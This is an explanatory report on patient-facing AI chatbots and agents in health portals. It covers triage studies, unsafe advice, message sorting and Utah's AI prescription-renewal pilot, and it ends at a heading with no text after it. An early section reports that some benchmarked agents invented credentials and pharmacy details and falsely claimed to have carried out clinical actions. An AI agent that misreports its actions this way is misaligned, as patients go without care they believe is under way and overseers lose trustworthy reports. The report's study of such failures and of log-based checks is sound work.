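In July 2026, Amazon published *PatientAgentBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that deal with patients. An agent is a language model that can take actions through other software, such as looking up a record or booking an appointment. Amazon has its own product in this market, an AI assistant that it launched in January for patients of One Medical, its primary care company, and opened to other people in March. Because Amazon helped define good performance for a type of product it offers, an independent team should repeat the test.

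The agents in the benchmark differed more in clinical safety than on any other measure except triage, and the best of them noticed risks specific to the patient. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined a request for a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, because the patient had asthma. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 declined to provide oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to a patient whose record listed buprenorphine, which doctors often prescribe for opioid addiction. A chatbot without access to the patients' records might have missed both risks.

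Some agents also made things up, including clinicians' credentials, pharmacy details and references to clinical trials. Others claimed to have taken a clinical action without sending any instruction to the software that would carry it out. Such a false claim can be as harmful as bad advice. A patient told that her blood pressure prescription has gone to the pharmacy may wait several days before she finds out that it hasn't.

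An AI reviewer that reads only the conversation would probably miss an agent's false claim to have done something, because the claim looks exactly like a true one. A much simpler program could catch it by comparing every action the agent claims with the system's log. This program makes no medical judgments, so it doesn't have the same weaknesses as a language model.

*PatientAgentBench* attributes most of the problems it found to the way agents gather context, confirm actions and communicate. These problems can appear with different models, although some depend on how capable the model is. A health system therefore can't rely on upgrading the model to remove them, and would need to retest the whole system after each major change.

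### Harm that leaves no trace in the conversation

Padmanabhan Premkumar, president of Hartford HealthCare Medical Group, defends PatientGPT by comparing it with what patients already do. He told Palmer it is better for them to use a health system they trust than "a random chatbot." Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York and senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, considers a hospital's chatbot structurally safer than one that can't arrange an appointment. He also thinks a health system takes on more risk than a consumer company when it puts its name on such a tool.

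The comparison is fair for patients who would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. But PatientGPT is inside a portal, where some patients would otherwise have written to their doctor and received a clinician's reply, even if it came later. Whether the chatbot makes patients safer overall depends on how many belong to each group, and on whether those who need a clinician still reach one.

Turner asked how Hartford would discover that PatientGPT had under-triaged a patient if the AI reviewer never flagged the conversation, and whether patients have a way to report harm. Reading transcripts more carefully would not catch every case. Suppose a patient describes mild stomach pain, the chatbot suggests an appointment later in the week, and her appendix bursts the next day. Both a clinician and an AI reviewer might consider the advice reasonable, because the conversation ended before anything went wrong.

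Hartford could look for such cases in its own records. Each week, software could list the patients who needed emergency care within three days of a conversation in which PatientGPT recommended something less urgent. Clinicians would then read those conversations, knowing the outcome. Some of the visits would be unrelated to the chatbot's advice, and some patients would have become worse in ways nobody could have predicted. The list would also miss patients who went to a hospital outside Hartford's network, unless that hospital shared its records.

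## What goes wrong when no clinician reads the answer first?

Researchers have found chatbots giving patients answers that were wrong at the time, though sometimes nobody could have predicted that a patient would get worse. Most of this research is about consumer chatbots, not portals. The best-known study tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

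### Under-triage

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also had findings such as vital signs or lab results. The team ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

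ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, accepting one level for half of the vignettes and two neighboring levels for the other half. The table covers the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses with the correct level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
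| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the last row. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, all to two cases, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses.

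The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. It then noted that he could still speak in full sentences, and advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The five responses that underestimated the urgency of ketoacidosis all came from the version with lab results, and one described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. So the chatbot often mentioned the danger sign but gave too much weight to facts that seemed to suggest less danger.

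The researchers also tested four classic emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the chatbot would miss a real emergency, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The results suggest that the chatbot was weakest when the danger lay in how the illness might progress.

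A clinician who read the asthma reply before it was sent could have called the man and listened to him breathe. But she might have missed the problem, as most physicians in Biro's inbox experiment missed the child's ketoacidosis.

### OpenAI's reply and the later tests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design gave a misleading picture of how ChatGPT performs in real use. The company also said it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics.

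The journal's reviewers raised similar objections in the study's published *Peer Review File*. One noted that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers write, and thought people in a true emergency would be more likely to call 911 than consult a chatbot. Another objected to forcing the chatbot to pick a single level, and pointed out that the 960 responses were not separate tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the answers. The researchers replied that real messages are often less complete than their vignettes, so the true error rate was unlikely to be lower, but they had no data on real use to support this. Follow-up questions could recover some of the missing facts, but the study did not allow any.

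In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. The table shows how often the models recommended less than immediate emergency care for the four emergency vignettes.

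| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, as in the Mount Sinai study | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One of four levels | 20.8% |

The 16.7% is not directly comparable with the original 52%, because the team used only the basic version of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four. The free-text answers were also less alarming than the 50% suggests. For the asthma case without test results, the answers recommended that the patient be seen that day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. Two of the six models also graded the answers, and they classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours." A physician who audited some of the answers thought same-day care was appropriate for that patient,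 so the correct answer is in dispute.

In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, the same team found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only four of 25 when it had to pick a level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how it was scored.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but the re-test points to another problem with direct replies. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get them. This plan is safe if the patient follows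 every step, but a patient who remembers only "get seen today" may book a late-afternoon appointment. A clinician could call, ask for the readings, and give the patient a single instruction instead.

Tests of other systems have had mixed results. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in a similar test that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended toward caution (*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*). *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese vignettes, found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for warning symptoms.

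### Over-triage

ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home. It usually suggested an ordinary appointment, and it sent none of them to an emergency department.

Missing information explains much of this over-triage. For a 24-year-old with a sore throat and a slight fever, the chatbot recommended a doctor's visit in 13 of 16 responses when it had only the symptoms. It never did so when the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count. Across all the nonurgent vignettes, over-triage fell from 95% without such findings to 34% with them. When a chatbot can't rule out a problem, recommending a visit carries little risk. A clinician might find a recent test in the chart, or decide that the patient can safely wait a few days.

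*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger tendency toward over-triage in mental health, where 763 of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers were too urgent. When the correct advice was an assessment within a week, the chatbots gave it only about 20% of the time.

Unnecessary visits take appointments from other patients. A portal that sent most patients with minor complaints to a clinician would also save the clinic little work.

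### Accepting someone else's reassurance

In half of the Mount Sinai runs, the message included a comment from a friend or relative, such as one playing down the symptoms. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. That does not mean a shift was 12 times as likely. The share of responses that shifted rose fourfold, and an odds ratio calculated directly from the counts would be about 4.5:

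(32 ÷ 208) / (8 ÷ 232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure is probably higher because the statistical model accounted for differences between vignettes. The interval is wide because there were only 40 shifts in total.

The data are less dramatic than Digital Health Insights suggested when it wrote that friends and family easily persuaded the chatbot. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. One peer reviewer said the comments included false alarm as well as false reassurance, which might explain why many shifts were toward more urgent care.

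A model may give too much weight to a relative's opinion in the message, or accept the patient's own explanation too readily. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested older chatbots in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. GPT-4o answered a question about treating sciatica in pregnancy without considering that the back pain could be early labor. It also took a parent's word that a child had swallowed a penny, although the object could have been a button battery, which is similar in size and would need emergency removal.

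Suppose the woman with the puffy lips had added, "My husband says it's my new lipstick." A clinician who read this before the reply went out might notice that the lisinopril was new too. Clinicians can also accept an explanation too quickly, but they can at least ask who examined her lips and when.

### Missed suicide risk

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only the symptoms and history, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the message also included normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of the 16, although those results are almost no use to a doctor in assessing suicide risk.

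The researchers then added five more scenarios, for a total of 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared for only four of the vignettes. It appeared for one of the six in which the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. It was more reliable for a patient who had not thought about a method, although having one usually indicates greater danger. Even when the banner was missing, ChatGPT Health always advised the 27-year-old to seek care within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the physicians had accepted as reasonable.

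The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study recognized most emergencies. They under-triaged 23 of 415 (5.5%, with a confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%), always by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these cases, the chatbot noted that the person was getting much worse but reasoned that there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. It also rated its confidence as high in all 23. The test messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, which a person in crisis may not provide. (Two of the authors work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.)

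jAImes, a German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, had the same problem with real users. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days of use, between November 2025 and March 2026. jAImes used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a library of 221 documents. Its instructions were to direct suicidal users to emergency help immediately.

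The researchers found three conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. In two, jAImes gave emergency contacts, but specialists considered the response inadequate. In the third, a person wrote about suicide shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and jAImes gave no crisis contacts. Clinicians had tested jAImes informally for six months before launch without finding the problem.

Nobody monitored the conversations live, and the team analyzed them only after the 129 days had ended. Because users were anonymous, the team could not contact this person or learn what happened. They later changed the system, and the same conversation now triggers the crisis response.

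In a portal, the health system knows who the patient is, so a clinician who reads a message like this can call her or send help. But if the message arrives at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until morning, requiring review first also leaves her without a reply until then. Software could immediately show her a crisis number and alert a clinician, if it recognizes the danger.

### Unsafe treatment advice

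Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions about adult medicine, women's health and children's health to four chatbots, mostly between September and December 2024. The questions were short, like those people type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat white patches?" Physicians judged whether each answer was acceptable without knowing which chatbot had written it.

Physicians rated 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as problematic, 27.5% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% of those from GPT-4o and 43.2% of those from Llama (mostly version 3.1). "Problematic" also covered poor writing and missing information. The share of answers that could harm a patient who followed them ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Only one physician judged each answer, and a second might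 have disagreed.

The types of mistake are more useful than the rates. Several answers recommended water for constipation or mucus without asking the child's age, although water can be fatal to young infants. Gemini said a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal. It also suggested potassium-rich foods to someone who wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly. That advice suits many people but could be dangerous for the woman taking lisinopril, which can raise potassium.

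The most common fault was not asking for information the answer depended on. A clinician who answers through a portal often knows the patient and can see her age, kidney function and medication list. Draelos and colleagues think this probably keeps physicians' rate of unsafe answers far below 5%, but acknowledge that nobody knows the actual rate.

jAImes still made treatment errors despite its narrower subject and curated library. An automated reviewer had rated 1,803 of its conversations as good. When neurologists read a random 100 of these, they found critical errors in four. One answer recommended an inappropriate drug for Parkinson's dementia, and another confused two Parkinson's medications. If the sample is representative, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations contained a critical error (confidence interval about 29 to 177). The study did not follow the users, so it can't show whether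 any acted on the advice.

### Triage tools with real patients

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, an October 2026 review, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues found only four prospective studies of triage tools that real patients had used. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event attributed to the tool.

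This sounds much better than the chatbot results, but all four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. The review found no eligible study of a tool that used a language model.

The absence of serious adverse events is also weak evidence, because none of the studies systematically assessed adverse events, although a Finnish team reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no harm to patient safety. The studies also defined errors differently. The 2% comes from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The 17.2% comes from the Finnish study, which still classified 97.6% of its assessments as safe because it counted many small underestimates of urgency as safe.

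The study most relevant to portals tested a COVID-19 triage tool inside MyChart, which 950 patients used in 1,129 sessions. The study reported that patients reached appropriate care sooner. Sixteen patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and the tool had recommended emergency care for 14 of them. But 53% of the patients for whom the tool recommended emergency care did not visit an emergency department in that time. Some may not have needed to go, and others may have ignored the advice.

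### Do these results apply to portals?

A portal system can have two advantages over a consumer chatbot: access to the patient's record and a way to transfer her to a clinician. However, American users can also connect their medical records to ChatGPT Health, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

Records should prevent some treatment errors, such as recommending potassium to the woman taking lisinopril. They should also reduce over-triage, as the strep test did. But in the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 56% of responses when test results were included and 47% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. Normal blood tests also made the suicide banner disappear. A portal may have years of normal results on file, so developers need to test whether these make the system less likely to recognize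 an emergency.

The option to refer a patient to a clinician helps only if the system uses it. If the system rates an asthma attack as able to wait until tomorrow, it will offer an appointment tomorrow, and the patient may trust this advice more because it comes from her own hospital. Hartford's red-teaming of PatientGPT, which has access to patient records and can escalate to clinicians, still found under-triage and invented details.

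The mix of patients differs too. As the peer reviewer suggested, most people who recognize a stroke will call an ambulance. So the emergencies that reach a portal are more likely to be ones the patient has not recognized, and these resemble the cases ChatGPT Health handled worst.

The error rates from consumer chatbots therefore can't be applied to portals, where the rates could be higher or lower. The same failures are still worth testing for, especially since researchers found similar ones in several different systems.

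### The harm of waiting

Direct replies also have to be compared with what patients do when no clinician answers. A patient who writes on a Friday evening may not get a reply until Monday. In the meantime she may call a nurse line, go to an emergency department, ask a consumer chatbot or do nothing.

OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) attributes a similar figure to ChatGPT Health, but OpenAI had opened that tool to only a limited number of users. Digital Health Insights reports that about 70% of ChatGPT health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. These figures show demand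 when and where care is hard to get, but they don't measure whether the answers helped.

The effect of sending AI replies without review depends on what patients would do if they got no immediate reply. In an invented example, 1,000 patients write to a portal in the evening about problems that need emergency care that night. If no reply comes before morning, 400 of them go to the emergency department anyway. If a chatbot answers immediately, it correctly tells 900 to go, and 700 do. It wrongly reassures the other 100, and only ten of those go, although 40 would have gone without its advice. In total, 710 patients get care that night instead of 400, but 30 stay at home because of the chatbot.

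If patients are better at recognizing emergencies, the benefit can disappear. Suppose 800 would have gone without any reply. With the chatbot, 780 of the 900 go, along with 20 of the 100 it reassures. The total is still 800, but 60 people who would otherwise have gone stay home because the chatbot reassured them. Prior review could prevent some of this false reassurance, but only if a clinician reads the messages that night.

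Nobody has the data to replace these invented numbers. None of the studies described here compared the health of patients who got a direct reply with that of similar patients who waited for a clinician. The studies of AI drafts measured how long replies took, not whether patients were harmed while they waited. Lange and colleagues found two randomized trials of patient-facing language models in real use, one in psychotherapy and one in referrals to specialists, but both measured how well the tools worked, not their safety after launch. So it is unknown whether immediate replies from a model would lead to fewer deaths, fewer emergency admissions or less serious illness than later replies from a clinician.

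## Which requests could be handled without prior review, and what do patients accept?

One compromise is to sort messages by risk, because a wrong answer about chest pain could kill a patient, while one about parking wastes a few minutes. Software would answer the safest messages directly, and clinicians would keep reading the rest.

### The case for sorting

AJMC cites an estimate that more than 30% of patients' messages are administrative. If that is right, sorting out these messages and answering them without review would leave clinicians almost a third fewer drafts to check. They might also read the remaining drafts more carefully, though no study described here has tested that.

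A message's risk depends on its topic, whether software can check the answer against a reliable record, and what else the patient might mention while asking.

| Request | What software could check the answer against | What the message might also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Change an appointment | The clinic's schedule | A reason the patient shouldn't wait |
| Renew a prescription | The earlier prescription and pharmacy records | A side effect, a pregnancy or a new drug |
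| Explain a test result | The laboratory report | Symptoms that change what the result means |
| Advise on a new symptom | Very little until someone asks more questions | Several problems at once |

Appointment changes are the most suitable requests for AI replies without prior review, and new symptoms are the least suitable. Some clinicians would want even replies about appointments reviewed. In *Writing patient messages with AI* (Today's Hospitalist), Timothy Burdick, the family physician who worked on Dartmouth's study of AI drafts, predicts that physicians will always have to oversee portal replies.

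Routine drafts also need a lot of correction. In the study by Poursoltan and colleagues (2026) that Xi summarizes, physicians changed scheduling details so often that these edits took more total time than edits to clinical interpretations, which were slower individually. Hypothetically, 100 scheduling edits of 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, while ten clinical edits of two minutes each would take 20.

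A physician may edit a draft only because they prefer to see the patient on another day, so not every edit corrects a mistake. But if a draft offers a follow-up visit in three months and the physician wants one in three weeks, the mistake is clinical even though it looks like scheduling. At Ohio State, too, drafts for clerical messages had at least as many faults as drafts for other messages. A health system that wants to send clerical replies without review would need software that checks every date, place and promise against its own records.

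### When a refill request contains a symptom

The harder problem is deciding which messages are routine. The woman taking lisinopril asked for a refill, mentioned puffy lips that were "mostly gone," and then asked about a blood test. Suppose a sorter labels the whole message "medications" and passes it to a system that answers refill requests without review. The system finds a valid prescription, renews it and tells her when to collect the tablets. Every step after the sorting works correctly, but she takes another dose of the drug that may be making her lips swell.

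A better sorter would split the message into a refill request, a symptom and a question about a test. But if the parts are then handled separately, the software could renew the lisinopril within a minute, while a nurse might not read the sentence about her lips until the next morning. The riskiest part therefore has to determine how the whole message is handled, including the refill.

The sorter also has to flag "puffy" as a symptom, even if the patient says it is "mostly gone." Developers can make it send more messages to clinicians, but that reduces the time saved. In a hypothetical clinic, 3,000 of 10,000 messages look clerical, and 60 of those also mention a new symptom.

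| Sorter | Harmless messages held for a clinician | Direct replies | Direct replies that overlook a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately cautious | 294 of 2,940 | 2,652 | 6 |
| Very cautious | 882 of 2,940 | 2,061 | 3 |

The moderately cautious sorter catches 90% of the hidden symptoms, but about one direct reply in 440 still goes to a patient whose symptom it missed. The very cautious sorter misses half as many but sends clinicians three times as many harmless messages. Clinicians would not catch all 60 symptoms either, given how many errors physicians missed in Biro's experiment, so the sorter's misses are best compared with theirs. A clinic could measure both by giving the sorter and its own staff the same old messages.

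Sorting messages can't detect a problem that the patient doesn't mention. For example, a patient who asks only for a refill may have a side effect that she hasn't connected with the drug. So a safe renewal system has to ask patients questions, even when the request looks simple.

### Utah's plan to withdraw review in stages

Utah has the most detailed public plan for letting software renew prescriptions with less and less review. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a New York company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally participate in renewal decisions. Patients use Doctronic's website rather than a hospital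 portal, but clinicians receive the same kind of renewal requests in their inboxes.

State officials and the company set the rules in a contract they signed in October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks this information against Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it works, and any side effects, new symptoms, recent illness, allergies, other medications and laboratory tests that were due.

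If the answers fit the guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, and Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

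The contract withdraws prior review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract sets a total of 250 patients and requires review of every case in the second phase, but two news reports describe the plan differently. Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean at least 2,250 checks because the contract's drug list uses at least nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

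In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), state officials wrote that the system must show consistent safety before the first phase ends, so reaching 250 patients isn't supposed to be enough. The contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but doesn't give a pass mark. Utah set one for a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medications. According to the Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

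#### Is a renewal routine?

Lisinopril is on Doctronic's list, so the woman with the puffy lips could have used this system. It would have asked her about side effects, which is safer than renewing the drug from her message alone. If she had reported the swelling, the software should have escalated her case. But if she had blamed the swelling on a new lipstick and answered "none," the pharmacy records would not have revealed it, because they would have shown only that she had collected her tablets.

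Those records leave out a lot that a doctor could find in a chart. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists as missing laboratory results, blood pressure readings, reactions after a single dose, new diagnoses, pregnancy, and notes showing that a doctor has stopped or changed a drug. Without those notes, an old prescription can still look active.

The office defended the pilot by comparing it with how people renew prescriptions now. In many practices, a covering clinician approves a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient. Utah's pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the software with an ideal doctor. But the office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and that missing information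 matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

The office also argued that the drug list already excludes medications that need routine laboratory monitoring. That isn't entirely convincing, because in its memorandum the office mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and recommends a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

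In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the state signed the agreement. The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that renewing a prescription often requires judging whether the patient's condition has changed. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash.

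The state then proposed extra rules for some drugs. Before each refill of apixaban or rivaroxaban (blood thinners) or clopidogrel (an antiplatelet drug), the software would ask about unusual bruising, other bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The state also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. It proposed no similar questions for lisinopril, although asking about swollen lips, tongue or throat would take only a few seconds.

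### The first five months

Utah published the first results of its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

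For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

Without prior review, pharmacies would have received those six renewals too, though some were probably harmless. The 91% covers only the software's decisions to renew. Physicians disagreed with the software on about 15% of all requests.

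Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second physician looked at the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. This method can only raise the approval rate, because the second physician apparently did not recheck the renewals that the first had approved. A fairer test would give the second physician a random mix of approved and questioned renewals. Neither figure would meet the pass mark of more than 98% that Utah set for Legion.

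Utah officials reasonably point out in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state licensing board, that the physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, no system could satisfy all of them. The slides also describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

The larger weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about swollen lips, or the patient forgot to mention them, the physician and the software could agree on a renewal that was wrong. The agreement rate measures whether the software draws the same conclusion as a doctor from the same facts, not whether those facts were complete.

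The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Utah has begun an independent evaluation of the company's data, but neither Fierce Healthcare's August account nor an October report in Hungarian, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), gives any results from it. Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot was still in its first phase nine months after the state announced it, and nobody has yet tested Doctronic's renewals without prior review.

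Utah had received no reports of a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians approved every renewal, so this result reflects the software and the physicians together. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

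There is also no evidence of benefit yet, and the state planned to measure most benefits in later phases. Running out of blood pressure tablets is dangerous, and the office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medications as prescribed. But patients stop taking them for many reasons. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including its cost, and faster renewals would solve only some of those difficulties.

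### What 250 clean reviews can exclude

Suppose physicians had checked renewals for 250 patients and found nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%. The table shows how likely physicians would be to find none at different true rates, if dangerous renewals occur independently and physicians recognize every one.

| True rate of dangerous renewals | Chance that 250 cases contain none | Chance that 1,250 cases contain none | Dangerous renewals per 10,000 |
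|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.6% | almost zero | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | almost zero | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 1 |

So 250 clean reviews would be good evidence against a system that endangers one patient in 50, but almost no evidence against one that endangers one in 1,000. Even if the second phase were also clean, bringing the total to 1,250 patients, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%.

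The calculation is too optimistic for individual drugs. With about 190 medications, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, although common drugs would have more. If five of the 250 took a blood thinner and all five reviews were clean, the true failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. Checking 250 renewals in each class, as Becker's Hospital Review described, would give the state much more information, because safe antihistamine renewals are not evidence that renewals of a blood thinner such as apixaban are safe.

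Physicians also miss things, and they might all miss a side effect that the software never asked about. Utah could learn more by phoning a sample of patients a week after their renewals and comparing their full charts with what the software collected.

The evidence needed to stop reviewing prescriptions before they are sent depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In one of Utah's newest pilots, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to patients who have no earlier prescription to renew. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, check those for the next 400 every week, and then sample at least 10% a month. Even if the first 100 reviews find no errors, the failure rate could still be 3%. That may be tolerable for the pilot's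 eight creams and gels, whose side effects are mostly dryness or peeling, but not for a blood thinner.

The same approach is spreading to other refills. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, in which August AI's software will renew long-term medications and screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warns of "scope creep," in which approval for one narrow use soon leads to much broader ones. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs if the system proves safe, though each addition would need its own evidence.

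#### Doctronic's malpractice insurance

Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI, which it calls the first of its kind. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the policy holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Insurance could help compensate an injured patient, and an insurer that expects claims has a reason to examine the system's record. But Mello points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have hardly begun to consider such claims, so the insurer has little experience for setting a price.

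The company's terms of service also seemed to contradict the policy. State officials found a clause in which Doctronic claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 they proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Their later slides for the licensing board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

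### What patients accept

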